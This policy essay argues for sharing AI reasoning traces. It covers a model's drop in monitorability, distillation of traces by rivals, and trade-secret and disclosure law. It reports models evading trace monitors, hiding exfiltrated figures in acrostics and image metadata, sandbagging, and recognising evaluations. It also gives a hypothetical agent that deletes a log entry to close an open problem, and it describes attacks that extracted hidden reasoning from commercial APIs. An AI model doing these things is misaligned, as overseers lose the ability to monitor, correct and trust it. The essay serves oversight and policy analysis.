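OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, listed the decline in monitorability among the seven most important points about the model's safety.

People outside the field could tell from a few numbers that something was wrong with OpenAI's Astra model. The Stack put the drop in monitorability in its headline, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported the controllability scores with the range of trace lengths. According to Davies and Bearman, Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Sam Altman about the model and called for a risk assessment.

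*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reported that the model was more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally, but omitted some of the detail in the system card. The system card supports this claim for some tests in which Astra knew about the monitor or had instructions to evade it. In ordinary tests, OpenAI attributed most of the decline to shorter traces and did not treat the vaguer wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

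The scores also couldn't show why the decline happened. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) describes a report in The Information that OpenAI had partly developed Astra with a technique that hides more of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called that report confused but gave no details. In the system card, OpenAI said it was quite confident that architecture changes had not caused the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them. Outsiders would need the architecture and training records to check either statement.

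OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests showed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever it uses tools.

This argument is reasonable, but it relies partly on flags from a monitor, and Astra's overall monitorability was lower than Sol's even when the monitor had access to both traces and actions. Some of the difference in flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Many severe acts, such as deleting someone's data, are visible without a trace, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Astra's traces also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. But when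 OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags.

OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not say what the limit was. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. thezvi quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading trace monitoring in some tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

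Publication did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, or a successor that was harder to monitor in some respects. Eleven weeks may have been too short to change a model already in development. But disclosure did help other people respond. Davies and Bearman report that researchers at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind had made separate proposals within two weeks of Astra's release. Redwood's Greenblatt and colleagues asked developers to report how long a computation their models can perform without readable intermediate steps, and to have outsiders verify the figure. Shah and Dragan of Google DeepMind suggested commitments or regulation to preserve transparent architectures.

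A developer could make its test scores matter more by announcing, before it tests a model, the score at which it would delay release. Readers could then check whether it kept its word. They can't do this with OpenAI because it hasn't specified its limit.

### Self-grading, comparison and gaming

Developers usually choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. The Astra disclosure shows that they will sometimes publish damaging results, but readers can't tell what a developer has left out. It helps when the same document includes results from outside evaluators, as Astra's system card does with findings from the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. However, Apollo used GPT-5.5 as the comparison for some of its results because it had not had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces.

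Rival companies can also test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. This reduces reliance on self-grading without involving the public.

Scores from companies that use different methods are also hard to compare, and even one company's scores over time can mislead. In earlier research, OpenAI's score on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to a statistical error. The test ran each problem 30 times with an intervention meant to change the model's behaviour and 30 times without it, then kept every problem on which the behaviour was more common with the intervention. But an intervention with no real effect will often appear to have one by chance. Late in training, the score partly measured whether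 the monitor could detect sandbagging that wasn't happening.

Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60 percent of the runs to choose problems with a convincing effect and the other 40 percent to calculate the score. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualified, so there is no score under the new rules. OpenAI released the code and most of the tests, withholding those that use private or restricted data. Other developers can therefore use the method and look for further errors.

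Common tests would make models easier to compare, but developers could more easily game them by training models to do well on them. Davies and Bearman therefore specify what developers should report and let them choose the tests. They hope that inconsistent results will expose gaming, for example if a model scores well on faithfulness while the monitor keeps missing its misbehaviour. The scores remain difficult to compare, however. Developers could publish results from both a common set of tests and private tests that they change regularly. A growing gap between the two sets of results would suggest that the common tests were no longer informative.

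A score can also improve for a bad reason. OpenAI found that monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol on one SHADE-Arena task. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous comments in the page's code. The score was higher because Astra hid the figures less well, which readers know only from OpenAI's explanation.

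The model itself might distort the results. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught fewer of its hacks. Asking it to be more monitorable did not help, so Astra seems unable to inflate its score. But the published score would still be too optimistic if a model wrote normally during tests and revealed less in real use.

Tests can still be useful when models recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores helped to rank the models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would behave well. OpenAI has not yet shown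 that the same is true of monitorability scores.

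## How much a rival can copy from reasoning traces

The main commercial reason for withholding raw traces is that a rival could train its own model on them. How much this matters depends on how many traces the rival needs and how much the traces add to the answers and summaries that every customer can already collect.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a company first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. The company saves each reply along with any reasoning it can get, then filters the collection, typically removing wrong answers, duplicates and problems that are too easy to be useful.

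Next, the company fine-tunes its own model, the student, on what remains. At each point in the text, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token the teacher produced. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the student gave it. The penalty is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 for one given 1 percent. Finally, the company tests the student on problems that weren't in its training data.

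A trace gives the student model far more to learn from than an answer does. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a few lines long, while the DeepSeek R1 traces used in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) averaged about 6,100 tokens. Each step in a trace also follows from earlier ones, so the student can learn to reach the answer in small steps instead of all at once.

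In the invented `days_between` case, a student model trained only on answers would get the finished patch, while one trained on the trace would also get the steps where the agent noticed the missing leap day and ruled out reversed dates. The model trained on the trace would learn the shortcut too, because the patch passed its test and a filter for correct answers would keep the example.

A serious competitor would probably follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that small models did best at mathematics when distillation came first and reinforcement learning second. Distillation increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more correct attempts to reinforce.

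### The early evidence

In January 2025, DeepSeek demonstrated distillation by fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own model, R1. Roughly three-quarters of the examples were reasoning tasks. According to DeepSeek's report, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same base model reached only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone. Chen and colleagues note that even the 7-billion-parameter distilled model rivalled OpenAI's o1-mini.

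The s1 study, published a few weeks later, used far fewer examples. Its researchers chose 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used traces from one of Google's Gemini models. After fine-tuning on these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, up from 8. It solved 17 when the researchers also forced it to reason for longer, a score 27 percent higher than o1-preview's.

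One explanation, which Chen and colleagues discuss, is that a well-trained base model already has most of the knowledge it needs and learns how to use it from a few good examples. If so, 1,000 traces may be enough to teach it a style of reasoning but not everything a leading model can do.

### What raw traces add now

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of training data from R1, whose traces are public. They fine-tuned two small models on 10,000 examples of each kind. Because R1 doesn't summarise its reasoning, they had another model write the summaries. They also used examples from a much weaker reasoning model than R1 to train a model to write plausible reasoning from the question, summary and answer.

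| What the student learned from | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 71.8% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 24.2% |
| Answers and raw traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

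MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and JEEBench also covers physics and chemistry. Fine-tuning on raw traces was clearly better than fine-tuning directly on answers or summaries, both of which made Qwen worse than it was with no fine-tuning. But on JEEBench, the reconstructed traces closed about 60 percent of the gap between summaries and raw traces for Qwen, and all of it for Llama. On a programming benchmark, raw traces helped Qwen only slightly and made Llama worse.

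None of the students came close to R1's score of 87.1 percent on JEEBench. Larger students and more examples would narrow the gap, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also doubts that distillation can close it. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports him saying that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones more cheaply.

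Zhang and colleagues then tried GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces OpenAI hides. Qwen scored 27.6 percent on JEEBench after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers. It scored 43.7 percent after training on reasoning reconstructed using R1, and the same after training directly on R1's public traces. Hidden traces are most useful to a rival when no open model is nearly as capable, but R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. A rival therefore gained nothing on JEEBench by using the closed model's reconstructed reasoning instead of R1's traces.

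Javaheri and colleagues found that more training can make raw traces even less important. They had a weak model expand the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini into full-length reasoning, then trained student models on either this text or the two models' real traces. After reinforcement learning, both groups of students did about equally well. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and were tested only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large company training a coding agent.

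Anthropic's own tests suggest that summaries offer more protection than this. According to a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company fine-tuned base models on production transcripts with and without its defences, which replace raw reasoning with summaries and paraphrase the comments an agent makes between actions. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and cybersecurity, though the results in biology were mixed. But Javaheri and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested the models without further reinforcement learning, the step that erased the difference in their own experiments. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

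Raw traces are therefore better training material than summaries, but a determined rival can probably recover much of the difference. Nobody has published a comparable test with a frontier-sized student model, so how much raw traces would help the companies most likely to copy them is uncertain.

### The alleged campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, said it had linked each campaign to a company through IP addresses, payment patterns, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic accused several more companies and reported much larger numbers.

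| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
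| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These figures count exchanges, not raw traces. Some of the companies also used Claude to grade other models' answers or clean up training data. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out reasoning before each answer, and that some of DeepSeek's earlier prompts asked Claude to describe the reasoning behind a finished reply. Reasoning that a model writes on request can be useful for training even if it differs from the hidden trace.

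Anthropic's February post contains no replies from the companies. In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six firms answered requests for comment.

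Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on the chips they need. Distillation is also a normal technique that developers use on their own models, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes a years-long debate over where standard practice becomes fraud. Using fake accounts is easier to condemn than the training. Still, the US agencies' advisory supports the general accusation, and according to Lawfare, Google has reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

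### The hidden traces recovered in August

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) that they had recovered hidden reasoning from the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had no originals to compare it with, so they checked its length against the number of reasoning tokens each company had billed. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three, and between 82 and 89 percent of the traces were within 5 percent of the expected length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries.

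A researcher named Green had reported a related weakness in May, but Panfilov and colleagues say the providers at first didn't acknowledge that it affected security. After the later findings, all the providers acknowledged the problem and changed their systems, and the published attacks no longer work.

The recovered traces also provided a small test of the accusations against Moonshot. When Panfilov and colleagues started Moonshot's Kimi K3 off with the opening of a Claude Opus 4.8 trace, the rest of its reasoning and its answer moved towards Claude's style. They saw no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling. This fits the claim that Kimi learned from Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot obtained the material.

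The episode weakens the claim that hiding reasoning traces protects them. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek had also recovered hidden reasoning from Claude, so at least two competitors may already have had the traces the company was trying to keep from them. Meanwhile, researchers who followed the terms of service had only summaries. Panfilov and colleagues describe how the recovered traces briefly let outside researchers check long-standing guesses about how frontier models reason.

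But hiding traces does slow competitors down and raise their costs. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for extracting reasoning, and most of them failed. The laboratory probably wouldn't have gone to that trouble if it thought summaries were just as good. A developer that refuses to show traces to a regulator for fear of copying should say how much more rivals could get if the regulator had a copy.

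### How many traces each channel would expose

A rough threshold for comparing the channels is 10,000 traces. Anthropic treats about that many transcripts as the minimum for a successful distillation attack, according to ai.rud.is, and student models trained by Zhang and colleagues improved with 10,000 examples. At the average length of R1's traces, 10,000 of them would contain about 61 million tokens. The threshold is cautious, because public collections of reasoning examples are much larger, at 114,000 to 1.2 million.

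The estimate assumes 20,000 tokens per test trace and 40 evaluations per Model Report, as in the earlier calculation of officials' reading time. For the Hugging Face investigation, it assumes that each of the 1,300 transcripts was a million tokens long, with a tenth of that being reasoning and the rest files, commands and their results. The archive in the table is the same size as the set of roughly 141,000 cybersecurity test transcripts that Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet.

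| What the readers hold | Traces | Reasoning tokens | Compared with 61 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: five samples from each evaluation | 200 | 4 million | 7 percent |
| Regulator: 50 samples from each evaluation | 2,000 | 40 million | 66 percent |
| Evaluators: the Hugging Face transcripts | 1,300 | 130 million | 2 times |
| Public: 500 selected test traces | 500 | 10 million | 16 percent |
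| Public: a full archive of cybersecurity tests | 141,000 | 2.8 billion | 46 times |
| Public: scores only | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The evaluators' collection contains few traces, but an agent's transcript can cover days of work, and a rival could divide one transcript into thousands of training examples. The Hugging Face transcripts would make a poor general training set because so many of the agents were working on the same problem. They might be much more useful for teaching a model to break into servers.

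Showing every customer the raw trace would give rivals the most to copy. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate it could have collected 10,000 traces in five minutes.

A thief would also have to break into a regulator's or evaluator's systems, while anyone can buy answers and summaries. Zhang and colleagues put the price of 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini at $173. The most capable models cost more, but the scale of the alleged campaigns suggests rivals can afford them. A few hundred traces held by the AI Office would therefore add little to the risk of distillation. The risk becomes serious if outside readers keep copies of whole archives, which they rarely need to do.

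### When a few traces are enough

These numbers don't apply when the secret is a method. Panfilov and colleagues note that traces can reveal how a developer trains its models as well as how the models reason. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent makes fewer mistakes if it stops every hour to list ways its plan might be wrong. A competitor could learn this from a single trace and train its own model to do the same without copying any text.

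Training transcripts would reveal the most to a rival, but the rival would still have to build similar tasks and pay for the training. A developer can remove the sensitive passages, but this works badly when a passage is also important evidence, as with the redactions to METR's October report on Anthropic. When evaluators need to see such a passage, the developer has to rely on their promise of confidentiality.

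### Protections that allow sharing

Evaluators who read traces in a reading room on the developer's premises could copy very little. Someone copying by hand at 40 words a minute would need more than six hours for one trace of 20,000 tokens. Taking photographs would be much faster, so the developer would have to ban phones from the room. There is little published evidence of what these arrangements cost. The main practical burden is probably computing, because the developer would have to provide an AI model inside the room for searching long transcripts.

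Limiting how many traces each account can see does little against a company with thousands of fake accounts. If the limit were 100 traces, a rival would need 100 accounts to collect 10,000. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts allegedly run by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Limits should work much better for readers whose identity the developer has checked. An academic allowed 500 traces a month would need 20 months to collect 10,000.

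Developers can also look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Javaheri and colleagues consider this approach more promising than altering individual replies, but they believe current systems mostly detect campaigns after they have happened.

Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model because safeguards that block certain subjects had degraded the results. Zhipu then turned to copying Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it judged to be less well protected. The safeguards also make it harder for customers with a legitimate need to get help with cybersecurity.

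A developer could delay publishing traces until it has released a better model. Distillers seem to prefer the newest model. When Anthropic launched one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A six-month delay would keep GPT-6 Astra's traces private until March 2027, more than three months after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. But the public would get any warning about the model's behaviour equally late, so regulators and evaluators would need immediate access to the traces. Delay also wouldn't protect a training method that the developer was still using.

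Antidistillation sampling defends against copying by changing the words a teacher model chooses so that a student model learns less from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two weaker versions had almost caught up with a student trained on normal text. The strongest version did lasting damage, but only because the teacher's text was so bad.

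*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the few sentences that matter most to a trace's reasoning. Student models trained on the altered traces did worse than those trained on the originals, and the text stayed more coherent than with earlier methods. Antidistillation sampling also looked effective before the students underwent reinforcement learning, so the new method needs the same test.

Watermarks are hidden patterns that could help a developer show where a rival's training data came from. They don't prevent copying, and Zhang and colleagues say it is unknown whether they would survive if a rival reconstructed the traces and then trained a model on them.

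Altering the text also conflicts with the purpose of sharing it, because the sentences that matter most to the reasoning are often the ones a monitor most needs. A regulator who received the altered version could misjudge what the model was doing. The US agencies recommend secretly altering replies to suspected distillers while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web warns that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing why. A developer using such defences would need to keep the original traces and give them to regulators and evaluators.

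## Whether reasoning traces are trade secrets, and what that permits

If a reasoning trace is a trade secret, its developer can sue anyone, including a rival, who steals it or breaks a promise to keep it confidential. But trade secret status doesn't normally entitle the developer to refuse a regulator's lawful demand for the trace.

### The legal tests

The EU and the US use similar tests. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

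- It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Under the definition in the US Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

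Competitors may discover a trade secret independently, or work it out by studying a product they lawfully have, which lawyers call reverse engineering. According to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, every US state's trade secret law permits this. EU law does too, unless a valid contract forbids it.

The table applies these tests to four kinds of information. The results are inferences from the two definitions, not court rulings.

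| Information | Secret? | Valuable because it is secret? | Reasonable steps? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace that a customer could have obtained | Not if the service displayed it | Rarely | Not if the service displayed it | Not a trade secret |
| A large set of hidden traces | Yes, even if a few have become public | Yes, because a rival could train on it | Usually | Trade secret |
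| A training method that a reader could infer from traces | Until it becomes generally known | Yes, if it improves models | Depends on who can read the traces | Trade secret, but others may infer it lawfully |
| An aggregate score | Until the developer publishes it | Doubtful | Usually, before publication | Weak claim |

Whether a single trace is a trade secret depends largely on how the customer could have obtained it. In early 2025 any customer could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, so an ordinary trace from that period is hardly secret. The hidden traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered in August 2026 are a harder case. A company could argue that getting a model to reveal encrypted reasoning is an improper way to obtain it, and the researchers could answer that they were testing a product they had paid to use. Even if it is secret, a trace about leap days is worth very little,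 and the European Parliament and Council excluded trivial information from protection.

A large set of traces has a much stronger claim to trade secret protection. The EU definition allows a collection to be secret "as a body" even if people know some of its parts, and the US definition expressly includes compilations. Encrypting the traces and showing customers only summaries are good evidence of reasonable steps to keep them secret. The steps don't have to be perfect, but a defendant might point out that the companies didn't at first treat a May 2026 warning about hidden reasoning as a security problem.

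A training method can be a trade secret even if no trace describes it outright. EU law forbids unauthorised copying of files from which someone could deduce a secret, so a thief couldn't escape liability by stealing only the traces. But a customer who worked out the method from reasoning that the developer chose to display could normally use it, unless the contract said otherwise. A confidentiality agreement would normally bar an evaluator from using a method learned from the same text. The evaluator might be liable even without taking copies, since the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, covers facts that an employee has memorised.

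Trade secret claims over aggregate scores are the most open to abuse. A rival can't build anything just from knowing that a monitor caught 60 percent of staged sabotage. But under the EU directive's introduction, likely harm to a company's "business or financial interests" is a sign of commercial value, so a developer could argue that a bad score has commercial value as a secret because customers might leave if they saw it. The same passage also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, which a court could use to reject a claim meant only to hide a safety problem.

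### Telling one reader or telling everyone

Publishing a trace ends its secrecy because competitors can then readily get it. Deleting it later makes little difference if others have kept copies. When Wijk and colleagues published 30 extracts from the Hugging Face transcripts, those extracts stopped being secret, but the rest of the collection remained secret. A method's secrecy is easier to lose, because a single published passage can reveal the whole method.

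A leak can have the same effect. The developer could sue the person responsible, as well as a rival that used the traces when it knew, or should have known, that they were stolen. But under the EU directive, courts should not enforce an order against someone who had no part in making the secret public.

Disclosure in confidence is different because it keeps the information out of general circulation. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator is a reasonable step to protect a secret, and EU law prohibits disclosing a secret in breach of one. Officials also have duties of confidentiality, including those in Article 78 of the AI Act.

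The directive also does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities. A developer therefore can't rely on it to refuse a request under Article 91 of the AI Act. The developer can only ask officials to keep what it sends them confidential.

### What happens to a secret in official hands

Once an authority holds a trace, a journalist or rival might ask for a copy. The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by EU institutions. Officials must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. If an exception covers only part of a document, they must release the rest. So the European Commission could withhold a passage about training and release one about misconduct, though it probably could not release the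 misconduct passage while it was still investigating.

The US Freedom of Information Act has a similar exception, Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Until 2019, companies required to submit information to the government generally had to show that releasing it would cause them substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

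The Supreme Court abandoned that test in a case about food stamps. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked how much each participating shop received from the programme every year. A trial judge found the predicted harm to retailers speculative and ordered the data's release. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

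This rule would make it easy to withhold reasoning traces. Suppose a developer gave a federal agency a trace in which a model deceives its supervisors. If the trace counted as commercial information, the agency could withhold it even if no competitor could profit from it.

The agency could avoid this by announcing in advance that it plans to publish the traces. The US Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises that information loses its confidential character if the agency has told the company it intends to publish the information. The Supreme Court left open whether information can be confidential without any assurance from the government. If the agency has no power to demand traces, developers who expect publication might stop volunteering them.

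The US Constitution also limits government disclosure of trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish companies' safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

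| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly, and the government might owe compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Publication of safety data on terms known in advance | No |

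Congress could therefore require developers to submit traces and state upfront that officials may publish safety findings from them. Promising confidentiality first and publishing later would be riskier. California and New York already exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws, so if either state later published reports it had received under that exemption, it might have to pay for any trade secrets it revealed.

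Monsanto had submitted its later data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. A law that ordered AI developers to publish traces without offering a licence in return might be easier to challenge. Developers could also argue that AI lacks the long history of government regulation that pesticides had, which was one reason the Court gave for rejecting Monsanto's claim about data from before 1972. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor doubted that reason even for pesticides. In a partial dissent reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, she pointed out that Monsanto was just as heavily regulated after 1972, when the Court thought the company could expect confidentiality.

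The 1978 pesticide law is a useful model for traces. It opened health, safety and environmental data to qualified requesters, but generally protected manufacturing processes unless the agency found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also barred the agency from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A similar law for AI could release evidence of misconduct and protect training methods, unless a method was itself dangerous.

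### A person's right to an explanation

EU data protection law gives some people a right to know how an automated decision about them was made, which can conflict with a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision.

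The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, but not to the full algorithm. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

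If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the decision must depend on the facts of each case.

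This could help a job applicant if an AI system had rejected them without meaningful human involvement. But the employer probably wouldn't have to hand over the raw trace, since thousands of words of reasoning are not concise. The trace also might not reveal the real reason for the rejection, as Yan and Hewitt found with models they had trained to be biased. Running the application again with one detail changed, such as a gap in employment, could tell the applicant more.

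The trace would be more useful to the authority, which could compare it with the employer's explanation. If the trace mentioned maternity leave and the explanation didn't, officials would have good reason to investigate. But an employer that uses a hosted model may never have received the raw trace, a situation the Court of Justice of the European Union didn't consider. Data protection authorities can also demand information from a company that processes personal data on an employer's behalf, so they might be able to request the trace directly from the developer.

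The ruling gives researchers and journalists no right to inspect traces, and it doesn't cover safety tests that involve no decision about a person. Its procedure could still work for other disputes. If a developer and an evaluator disagreed about a redaction, they could show the passage to an independent person, who would decide what the public may read.

### Redactions in California and New York

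California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on what developers may redact from the safety frameworks and transparency reports they must publish. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same list.

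A developer that redacts something must do two things:

- It must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it in the published document, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting.
- It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A note such as "We removed two paragraphs about how we grade agents, because competitors could copy the method" would probably meet the first requirement. A note with only "Confidential information removed" gives readers much less information, and a developer would have trouble justifying it if a fuller description were safe.

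These rules preserve evidence but don't provide routine checks on redactions. The redaction provisions don't require developers to send the state an unredacted copy. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new office that will oversee the law in New York can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for one.

Developers can also avoid the redaction rules, and the need to explain any redactions, by leaving traces out of their reports. Both laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but neither specifically requires the transcripts behind them.

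The ban on false statements may offer more protection. Both laws prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that found serious sabotage in its traces and then reported finding none could therefore break the law even if it redacted nothing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million, which may have much more to gain from concealing a problem.

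### The dispute over the trade-secret label

Developers argue that forced disclosure would let competitors benefit from expensive work. In the clearest recent example, which concerns training data rather than traces, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training datasets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports xAI's claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and force the company to share valuable data without compensation.

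Critics reply that secrecy prevents people from judging products they use. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting greater transparency, argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how their systems work. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published the dataset summaries that California requires. This suggests that xAI may have exaggerated the harm of disclosure, although these high-level summaries reveal far less than a raw trace could.

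In March 2026, the trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes xAI's property claim as too abstract, because the company had to show that the information it would have to disclose qualified as a trade secret. The same approach would require a developer to identify which passages in a trace are secret instead of claiming that all traces are. But Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

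Both arguments can apply to the same few sentences. Suppose a developer has its agents stop every hour to list problems, and lowers their grades for each problem that remains open. Suppose also that an agent writes this during a test: "Hourly list. Problem 1: the backup failed and the log shows it. Open problems cost marks. Delete the log entry and problem 1 is closed."

The developer has a good argument that the hourly list and the grading rule are trade secrets, if they work and aren't widely known. Its argument for hiding the deletion is much weaker, because a competitor can't build a better model by learning that an agent tampered with a log.

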